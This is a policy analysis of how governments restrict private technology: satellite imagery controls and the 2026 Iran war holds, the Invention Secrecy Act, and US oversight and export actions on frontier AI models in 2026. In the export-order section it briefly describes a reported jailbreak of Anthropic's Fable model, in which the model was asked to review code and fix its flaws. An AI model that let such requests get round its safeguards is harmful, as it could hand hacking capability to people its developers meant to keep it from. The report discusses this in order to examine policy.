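Licences also let the government order an operator to temporarily stop taking or distributing pictures of an area, a power known as "shutter control". The government has never formally used this power, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. Because the order would go to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, it would be harder to challenge under the First Amendment.

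The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1996 set a special limit for Israel by barring US agencies from licensing images of it more detailed than those already available from commercial sources. In practice, the limit was 2 metres per pixel. The French Pléiades satellites were taking 0.5-metre images there from about 2012, but NOAA did not change the American limit, to 0.4 metres, until 2020. Archaeologists and human rights researchers who relied on American images of Israel and the Palestinian territories had to work with far less detail for about eight years after the reason for the limit had gone.

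### Rules that depend on foreign rivals

NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) applied a similar comparison to the whole industry, sorting satellites by whether anyone else can already supply much the same data. An earlier draft would have sorted them by whether they posed a low or high risk. The Space Review called the change a surprising turn in the industry's favour.

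| Tier | Who already offers similar data | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sellers outside US licensing, mostly foreign | Apply only a few basic conditions |
| 2 | Only other US-licensed companies | Also order temporary halts |
| 3 | Nobody | Also add temporary conditions, normally for one year and for three at most |

Any halt must cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary. The Commerce Department says the rule removes most limits on how companies operate, including those on image resolution, and stops officials from adding conditions after they issue a licence. In 2023 the department dropped 39 of the temporary conditions it had placed on the most novel satellites.

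The reasoning is that blocking an American company does little for security if the enemy can buy the same image elsewhere. Officials therefore have no shutter control under a first-tier licence, even in a war. This may be one reason they turned to requests in 2026.

### Control by purchase

The government can also keep images off the market by buying them. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon's mapping agency paid about $1.9 million for a month of exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the country. It renewed the deal once and then let it lapse. One contract was enough because no other commercial satellite could then take such detailed pictures. Buying the images also let the government avoid a legal fight with news organisations over shutter control.

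Exclusivity was cheap because it covered a single country for two months and the seller had no competitor. The same arrangement would be much harder today because journalists can turn to European, Asian and South American satellites, and the Pentagon would have to buy from all their operators.

Ordinary government purchases may give officials more influence than exclusive ones. The NRO spends about $400 million a year on commercial images, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A company that loses this business can fail. Space Imaging missed out on a large government contract in 2004, and less than two years later a smaller rival that had won a similar contract bought it and became GeoEye. After the government planned to cut its spending in 2012, GeoEye merged with DigitalGlobe, which left one American seller of the most detailed images. Defense One (2025) reported that in June 2025 the Trump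 administration was considering cutting the NRO's main commercial programme from $300 million a year to $200 million.

But government money also helped build the public market. The mapping agency paid about half the cost of the GeoEye-1 satellite, whose operator then sold pictures to other customers.

### Ukraine and the Iran war

In March 2025, after Trump paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, the United States suspended Ukrainian access to a website with commercial satellite images that the US government had bought. Ukraine could still buy images, but it lost this free supply even though no company had broken a contract and no official had used shutter control. The suspension ended within days.

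The restrictions during the 2026 Iran war were much larger. They mainly concerned Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose roughly 200 satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day.

| Date in 2026 | What Planet did |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Delayed new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days |
| March 11 | Extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran |
| April 4 | Withheld images indefinitely, going back to March 9 |
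| Early July | Restored about 250,000 images |

In March, Planet and its competitor Vantor (formerly Maxar, which had absorbed DigitalGlobe) said no government had ordered them to restrict access, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet had, however, consulted experts inside the government. For the April hold, by contrast, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of the conflict, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Vantor told CJR it had received no explicit request and was following its own long-standing policies.

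Planet's earlier delays applied to commercial customers, according to Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*. US agencies presumably kept their access, so for almost four months the government could probably see recent images that commercial customers could not. The images restored in July show damage to nearly 800 military sites in Iran, as Кенер (2026) reports in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*.

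The reopening was incomplete. In October the reseller Apollo Mapping told customers, in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, that the areas it could not supply had shrunk significantly but not disappeared. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that in November the New York Times described restrictions across much of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces are not officially stationed.

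Congress may replace requests with legal restrictions. In July the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would block companies from sharing "sensitive imagery that could harm national security" with the public, according to Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*. The committee has also asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry. Either step could reverse much of the 2020 rule.

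### Did foreign competition force openness?

The written rules support this explanation unusually well, because the 1994 directive, the limit on images of Israel and the 2020 rule all refer to what other sellers offer. The timing of the first two steps also fits, since France and Russia were selling images before American companies could.

Foreign competition explains the 2014 decision less well. Airbus, the main European seller, did not offer 0.3-metre images until 2021, so the United States was moving ahead of its competitors, and no foreign product had made the old limit pointless. DigitalGlobe wanted new customers, and officials wanted a strong American industry that they could also buy from. Fear of future competition may have contributed. Even the early changes had more than one cause, because the end of the Cold War left defence contractors looking for civilian work in the 1990s.

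The Israeli case shows that competition can take a long time to change a rule that has political support. Companies will also sometimes withhold images even when foreign substitutes exist, as they did during the Iran war. Reporters covering that war bought pictures from Airbus and used free ones from Copernicus, the European Union's satellite programme. The Washington Post also used images released by Iran, after checking them against older Planet pictures and Copernicus images. It found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Better American images would have made the work easier and more precise, but withholding them did not prevent it.

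Foreign sellers can also join a restriction. In April the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) asked the Pentagon to get Airbus to withhold images, since Airbus has US defence contracts. He suspected that Airbus had supplied pictures of a Saudi air base that a Chinese company, MizarVision, had posted online. His evidence included a simulation in which at least one of four Airbus satellites could have photographed the base during two daily windows of about ten hours each. The simulation does not show that Airbus took the pictures or sold them to MizarVision.

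In July the EU said it would delay Copernicus images of the Gulf of Oman at America's request, then declared the decision void two weeks later. In November it confirmed that it was restricting some images but would not say of which areas, according to Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). China is less likely to cooperate. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply pictures of the same areas, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

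Competition therefore seems to make secrecy less effective and, over years, to lead governments to relax it, but it does not guarantee that the public will have satellite images when it needs them.

### Public images as a check on governments

In 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used Planet's images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. Sixty years earlier, counting another country's missiles from space required a secret CIA programme.

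Public images can also provide evidence against the government that licenses them. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. The Pentagon initially disputed that the United States was responsible. Reporters concluded from satellite images and videos that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk, and US military investigators later reached the same conclusion, according to news reports cited by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

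Planet began restricting access a week after the strike. The stated reason, that Iran could use recent pictures to aim at American and allied forces, is plausible. According to the Select Committee's letter, Iran hit the Saudi air base on March 27, wounding at least 12 Americans, a month after MizarVision began posting images of aircraft there. Aircraft move, so the early pictures alone would have been of limited use, but MizarVision also posted newer ones. In May, CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran had other sources.

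Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem". He guessed that embarrassment over what the images had revealed led to the indefinite hold. Nobody has published proof of that motive, but his objection to the length of the hold is strong, because a month-old picture of a bombed building is much more useful to an investigator than to a missile crew.

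Commercial satellite images therefore provide a real check, but one that is easily interrupted. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick thinks independent images matter most in the 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute, and even a four-day delay covers that whole period. Investigators are also vulnerable when they depend on one company, especially one whose fastest-growing business is defence and intelligence.

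### How far AI resembles this case

The satellite and AI cases are most alike in officials' use of informal requests. In 2026 the NSA asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause work on breaking encryption, and they reportedly agreed, much as Planet did over Iran. Unlike the satellite companies, Anthropic does not depend on government contracts, so officials may be able to restrict a technology by request even when they are a minor customer, if the company shares their concern or fears other kinds of pressure.

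Governments built the first imaging satellites, so licences let companies do something they had not been allowed to do. AI companies, by contrast, already sell frontier models without a general licence. Requiring one would take away a freedom they have now and could close the market.

A version of the 2020 rule might still suit AI. Regulators could restrict a capability until foreign developers had something similar. With open-weight competitors only months behind, some restrictions would expire quickly. But officials can compare satellites largely by pixel size and how often they pass overhead, whereas models differ in many abilities that are harder to measure. And while another seller of 0.5-metre images adds little danger if several already exist, another model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon might add a lot, particularly if its safeguards are weaker.

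Delaying release also works differently for AI models than for satellite images. A picture of a military base loses most of its value to an attacker within days or weeks, so Planet could safely release it later, but a model's hacking skills stay dangerous until defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. A temporary restriction could give defenders time to fix them, as Anthropic intended with Claude Mythos Preview, but nobody can know in advance how long that will take.

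The parallel between satellite imaging and AI is weakest where public images have been most useful, in checking official claims. A commercial satellite and a spy satellite photograph the same ground, so a reporter can check an official's account of an air strike without seeing classified pictures. A researcher who buys access to a public model learns much less about a classified one, because an agency might have retrained its copy, removed the safeguards or connected it to secret databases. The researcher could find that the public version often mistakes civilian lorries for missile launchers and still not know whether the military's version does.

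## Inventions placed under secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions, even those developed entirely with their own money. It is a rare case of a law that can make private technology secret without its owner's consent. When US officials wanted to keep satellite images from the public in 2026, by contrast, they mostly asked the companies. The Act would affect very little frontier AI, however, because it applies only to people who seek a patent.

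### How an order works

A patent is normally an exchange. The inventor publishes how the invention works and in return gets the exclusive right to it for a limited time. A secrecy order holds up both sides of that exchange. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a law firm's guide, describes the process:

1. The Patent Office screens every new application for sensitive subjects such as weapons, nuclear technology and encryption.
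2. It sends the applications it flags to agencies such as the Navy, the Department of Energy or the NSA.
3. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue an order.
4. The applicant may not disclose the invention without permission. The Patent Office continues to examine the application but will not publish it or grant a patent.
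5. The order lasts for up to a year. The agency can renew it any number of times if it finds that the national interest still requires secrecy.

Secrecy orders can last longer without renewal during a war or national emergency. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950, so annual renewals did not really begin until 1979.

Anyone who knowingly breaks a secrecy order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Patent Office can also treat the application as abandoned, which ends any claim to compensation.

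An applicant can petition to have the order lifted, but the Patent Office forwards the petition to a defence agency for a decision. An applicant who is refused can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Although thousands of orders are in effect, USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that there will be only five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to change one or allow some disclosure. The Patent Office accepts petitions only on paper and keeps the files in a locked vault, according to USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026). Some inventors may not petition because they think it is hopeless, but many applicants are government contractors who have little reason to object.

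Inventors can claim compensation for losses caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. If an inventor and the agency cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

Inventors have difficulty proving losses on a product they were barred from disclosing. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), a court accepted that lost financing and licensing deals could justify a claim. After a trial, the inventor still received nothing because the evidence of damage was too speculative.

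### Three types of order

The orders vary widely in severity. The table combines the Patent Office's descriptions with its count of new orders in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended on September 30.

| Type | What it does | New orders, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: foreign filing permitted in certain countries | Controls exports but allows disclosure for legitimate business purposes | 145 |
| 2: classified information | Makes the applicant handle the technical details like any other classified material | 103 |
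| 3: general | Applies where the other two do not, and normally forbids any disclosure without permission | 108 |

About 41 per cent of the new orders were Type 1 orders, which are mainly export controls. A company under a Type 1 order can still discuss its invention with American business partners.

### How common the orders are

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists the yearly totals that the Patent Office releases. The last column counts John Doe orders, which cover private inventions in which the government has no property interest.

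| Fiscal year | In effect at year end | New | Lifted | John Doe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New orders nearly tripled in 2024. The Navy asked for 168 and the Air Force for 113. The Defense Technology Security Administration, which deals with exports of military technology, asked for 46, up from two. The reason for the jump is not clear from the figures, but there were no John Doe orders, which suggests that private inventors had little to do with it.

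In the video *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) gives 6,543 secrecy orders in effect and 18 John Doe orders for fiscal 2025. If he is right, the number in effect grew by only 72, compared with 316 the year before, so the surge may have been temporary.

John Doe orders made up only 76 of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, or about 11 per cent. Their share was higher in 2016, at 49 of 121. Most orders cover work from government laboratories or contractors, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as "the government silencing itself". The state is usually protecting technology it already paid for, so these orders are poor evidence that private capability is moving into secret programmes.

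The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so even in 2024 only about one in 1,700 led to a secrecy order. From 2005 to 2015, 1,171 of 5.8 million applications led to orders, or about one in 5,000. During the Second World War, the rate was about one in 25, roughly 200 times as high. The law gave officials similar powers in both periods, so they could expand secrecy by about this much in a crisis without much new legislation.

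Nobody outside the government knows how many of the current orders involve AI. The criteria for secrecy orders were still secret when the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reviewed the system, though the public can read a 1971 list of sensitive technologies and a redacted list from 2009.

### What wartime secrecy did to invention

The wartime secrecy orders are the best evidence of how compulsory secrecy affects a technology. Congress authorised them in July 1940, and the Patent Office issued more than 11,000, covering inventions such as radar and synthetic rubber. On November 30, 1945, it lifted nearly all the orders still in force. Gross (2022) used this sudden end to measure their effects in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*.

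Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in the archives of three wartime agencies. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret after 1945. One of his comparison groups was 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy but left open. If the review itself had caused the effects, they would have appeared in this group too.

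Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, and the secret patents eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations from later patents as typical ones from the same field and year. Comparing secret patents with open ones would therefore be misleading, so Gross compared inventions that stayed secret for different lengths of time. Most orders ended at the same time, so an application from 1940 could be secret for five years and one from early 1945 for only a few months. For applications from 1940 and 1941, secrecy added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent, roughly doubling it.

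Gross studied organisations that had patented before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order. The higher the share of an organisation's wartime patent applications in a field that received orders, the more likely it was to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some organisations stopped patenting altogether for a time. The effect came mainly from organisations with the highest shares, and was strongest among those with fewer than 20 earlier patents or no contract with the government's wartime research office.

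**Follow-on invention.** Among patents from organisations without such contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the difference among open patents. By another estimate, the secret patents from 1945 received about 1.65 times as many citations. Most of the gap came from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and it then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed later inventions more than it prevented them. Gross detected no effect on contractors' patents, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to share their work with military suppliers.

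**Commercialisation.** DuPont received more secrecy orders than any other chemical company. Gross searched five of its product catalogues for 572 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime chemical patents. About 10 per cent of the stems from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue, but practically none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. DuPont seems to have kept products based on the secret patents off the market while the orders lasted and sold them later.

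The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret. Gross tracked how often new technical words from patent titles appeared in other patents and in books Google has scanned. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from open ones. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped, just as the orders ended.

This is good evidence that the inventions stayed unpublished, but not that enemies failed to learn of them. Soviet spies, for example, obtained the design of the atomic bomb without relying on published patents. Other wartime security measures also kept sensitive work secret, so the orders may be only partly responsible for the lack of publication.

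The evidence on the harm from secrecy orders also has gaps. Firms that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Gross doubts this because large firms, which could have switched to trade secrets most easily, were the least affected. The commercial evidence comes from a single company. The earliest follow-on inventions are missing because the Patent Office only began printing citations on patents in 1947.

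If a similar policy applied to AI, start-ups would probably suffer more than the leading developers, which resemble the large wartime firms with government customers. Leading developers might even benefit if secrecy stopped smaller rivals from building on each other's work.

### Davida and Nicolai

In April 1978, two private patent applications for encryption devices received secrecy orders at the NSA's request. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a device for encrypting computer data. Carl Nicolai and three partners in the Seattle area had invented a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios, and hoped to sell it to ordinary people.

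Davida's university objected publicly, and the government lifted his secrecy order in June. Nicolai's group took its case to the press, but the government didn't lift that order until October. Both devices were much less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb. After the protests, the NSA turned to voluntary review instead.

The inventors won without a court ruling on whether the orders were constitutional, and a later challenge also ended without such a ruling. In 2014 Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force over orders on their invention, arguing that the Act violated their freedom of speech and took their property without fair payment. The court dismissed the free speech argument because the Air Force had already lifted the orders. The couple settled for $63,000 in December 2015.

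The government can lift a secrecy order when an inventor contests it, and so avoid a precedent that might limit the Act. This helps inventors who object forcefully enough but leaves the law unchanged for everyone else.

### Why most AI work escapes the Act

Suppose a company discovers a training method that makes models much better at finding software flaws. If it applies for a patent, officials can read the application and perhaps order the company to keep the method secret. The Act gives them no power over the method if the company doesn't apply.

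The company would lose little by not applying for a patent. Patents are most valuable for things that competitors can take apart and copy, such as drugs or machines. Customers who use a model over the internet cannot easily tell how the company trained it, so the company can protect the method as a trade secret. In 1945, the officials who ran the wartime programme worried that secrecy orders in peacetime would lead inventors to hide their work.

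A company under a secrecy order might still be able to sell its model. The order would forbid the company to disclose the training method, but the model's answers to customers would not necessarily reveal it. An agency might argue that the answers revealed too much, and it is unclear who would win.

Under a secrecy order, officials would see the patent application, which describes the method, but would not receive the weights, the training data or the computers needed to run the model.

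The Act is therefore a weak mechanism for moving frontier capability into classified programmes through legal pressure. Orders are issued in response to patent applications, not lawsuits or release rules. Legal pressure could indirectly lead to more orders if developers responded by doing more government-funded work and seeking patents on the results, but the capability would then have moved to the government before any order was issued.

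The Act could become more relevant if Congress widened it. In 2012, prompted by the House of Representatives, the Patent Office asked for comments on using secrecy orders to protect "economic security", so that American companies would get the full benefit of their research. Business and legal groups replied that this would discourage research or push it out of the patent system. Congress did not adopt the idea. An economic test could have covered almost any important advance in AI, but developers could still have avoided it by not seeking patents.

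### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" doctrine has no such gap, because it applies whether or not anyone seeks a patent. It covers information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. In 2001 the Department of Energy used this power to classify the Australian company Silex Systems' privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers. Silex could still develop the method with American partners under security controls.

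A similar law for AI could cover trade secrets and unpublished research. But nuclear weapons are a fairly narrow subject and making one requires rare materials, while AI research overlaps with ordinary software and mathematics. A graduate student who found a more efficient training method might not know that discussing it was illegal, and officials would have to decide which of thousands of new papers mattered.

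The main test of the nuclear rule came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government sued, and in March a federal judge blocked publication because of the danger of nuclear war. In September another newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article in November.

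The injunction delayed one article by several months but did not keep the information secret. The case ended before a higher court could rule, so the law remained unsettled. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, describes it as still the only case in which a court has directly considered information that is secret from the start.

### Free speech and AI research

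A "prior restraint" is a government order that prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say their disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

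Mark and Scher think courts would apply that demanding test if the government tried to classify private AI research. In September 2025, they doubted that the government could meet it by citing speculative risks, even risks of human extinction, because AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power as nuclear weapons had.

The secret cryptographic discoveries of 2026 give the government a stronger argument, because it could point to a particular method and the systems it threatens. A court might well allow a temporary ban on publishing a practical attack while banks and agencies replaced their encryption. That argument would not justify classifying all AI research on cryptography, much of which helps defenders. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that limits on the search for weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government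 more exposed.

The First Amendment may protect models less than papers about them. Mark and Scher expect it to cover the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, though perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university. They think it probably does not cover weights, because these are numbers that instruct a machine rather than communicate ideas between people. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

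The legal requirements for licensing speech are easier to meet than the test for banning it outright. According to Mark and Scher, a licensing system that restricts speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government must justify each refusal. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law to authorise one. The government may therefore find it easier to stop a company from releasing a model than to stop its researchers from explaining how they built it.

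A company or researcher can also agree to secrecy, which largely avoids the constitutional problem. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his earnings from a book because he had broken a promise to submit it for review. AI researchers who accept a security clearance make similar promises. The reported pause in cryptographic research in 2026 also began with a request, so no court had to decide whether the government could have ordered it. For frontier AI, such agreements are a far more practical route to secrecy than the Invention Secrecy Act, but developers must be willing to sign them.

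## Government and internal channels for frontier AI in 2026

In 2026, US agencies obtained frontier models mainly by agreement with the companies that built them. Some agreements let officials examine new models before release, and others put commercial models on classified networks. Officials could punish companies that refused, so the agreements were less voluntary than they looked. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their most capable models for their own staff. Keeping models internal also limits outside scrutiny, but it does not give the government access to them.

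### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The full text, which appears as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Section 3 works like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
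2. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models pass it. These are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners that get early access.
5. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or advance permission for developing or releasing a model.

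The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become a covered frontier model for that reason. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because that period runs before release to trusted partners.

The NSA can designate a model whether or not its developer takes part. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected that the agency decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). But designation imposes no duty by itself. Under the order, a developer can decline to hand over the model and release it anyway. According to an analysis on the legal website Just Security, the President could not lawfully have required permits without a statute authorising them, and courts would have blocked an attempt.

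Early access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, which seem meant largely to protect the developer's secrets while officials have the model. It is unclear whether these conditions would allow the NSA to use an unreleased model in its own spying, because the order leaves such details to a framework that the White House has not published.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary review could miss important models if major developers stay out or officials set the criteria too narrowly. It also points out that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would give hackers a valuable target.

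The order also requires officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This suggests that the government did not intend to keep models capable of hacking for itself. But a companion memorandum, signed three days later, told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff.

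### The export order of June 12

The government's most forceful action was the Commerce Department's directive of June 12, which came ten days after the order and did not rely on it. The directive led Anthropic to switch off both Fable 5, which the general public was using, and the more tightly held Mythos 5 for everyone. Its ban on foreign nationals covered even Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter did not explain the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards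 before launch.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outside critics also faulted the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary. A report from Amazon apparently prompted the decision, without formal testing or an agreed threshold. The article says it is unclear whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

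Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Fable returned to the market, and Anthropic went ahead with plans to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries through Project Glasswing, its programme for selected partners. Axios thinks the administration's handling of frontier models is also meant to gain influence over allies that want them.

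### How officials came to approve customers

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners. It did so at the government's request, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the restrictions were tighter than OpenAI had expected, that the government had to approve each customer, and that only about 20 partners got access at launch. OpenAI said this should not become the "long-term default", since it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users.

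The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that by July 8 the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for about a month before the limited release, so the government was roughly six weeks ahead of the public. That may overstate its lead, since a preview can mean a demonstration rather than use of the model. By comparison, GCHQ's shortest lead in public-key cryptography was at least two years. DiMolfetta reports that GPT-5.6 reached federal customers through OpenAI's authorised government service only in August, so many civil servants got it after the public did.

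The public also soon gained access to similar hacking capability. The strongest version of GPT-5.6 went on general sale about three months after Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release. OpenAI says the model is competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's safeguards block many hacking requests, so ordinary customers got slightly less capability than Anthropic's partners had.

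*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that officials were now dictating which companies could have the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners. Quartz (2026) explains that under a new programme, Gold Eagle, companies would need the US government's approval before bringing partners into a launch. A White House official responded that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

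Both accounts could be partly true, because approving a list of early customers is different from approving a release. But whatever officials call the arrangement, a company that cannot choose its first customers has lost some control over its product.

### The framework nobody can read

The White House finished its AI framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is unclassified, but its tests and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, while the open-source community had much less opportunity to do so. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules.

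Officials did reveal that the review would exempt open models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported after an August 4 White House meeting with technology companies. A developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, which is the hardest kind of release to reverse. This incentive to publish counts against the claim that release rules drive models into secrecy, but it is probably weak for the leading American companies, which would be giving away the product they sell.

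The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether a participating developer could still share a model with foreign governments. A public-records suit to obtain the text is pending.

The government may also have stopped publishing some of its test results. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the centre's public work on security flaws in Chinese models and asks the administration to let it publish where possible. If the reports were right, the government cut off a source of public information about models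 that were still on sale.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, concludes that these arrangements amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Its case is strong for June, when OpenAI accepted a restriction two weeks after Anthropic lost two products. It is less clear how the system has worked since. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not say which companies were taking part, and DiMolfetta found nothing in Kosiba's remarks to show that the pre-release programme was fully operating.

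### Which companies are on classified networks

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. It lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some mainly provide computing infrastructure. The agreements cover networks for secret data and others for the most highly classified work, and they allow "lawful operational use".

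The arrangement was less complete than the announcement suggested. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some companies were still settling the details and that the Pentagon did not disclose when the models would arrive or what it would pay. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it was irresponsible to rely on a single partner. He was alluding to Anthropic, whose Claude models were already in use on classified networks through the contractor Palantir's software.

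The terms differ between companies, as does how much of them is public. OpenAI has published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's terms are known mainly from press reports, including Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) and a 9to5Google report. Anthropic has described its Claude Gov models for national security customers, but in little technical detail.

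| Company | Limits on use | How the government version may differ |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Any lawful purpose, with restrictions on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and some automated decisions; intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards and will not supply a version without safety training |
| Google | Any lawful use; Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions | Google must help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks |
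| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Claude Gov refuses less often when handling classified material and is better at intelligence documents, relevant languages and cybersecurity data |

The published clause in OpenAI's contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limit. The company also relies on practical barriers. Its models run in the cloud and not on drones, its filters can detect forbidden uses, and staff with security clearances help run the system. These are real checks, but OpenAI has a commercial reason to describe them favourably, and few outsiders can observe them.

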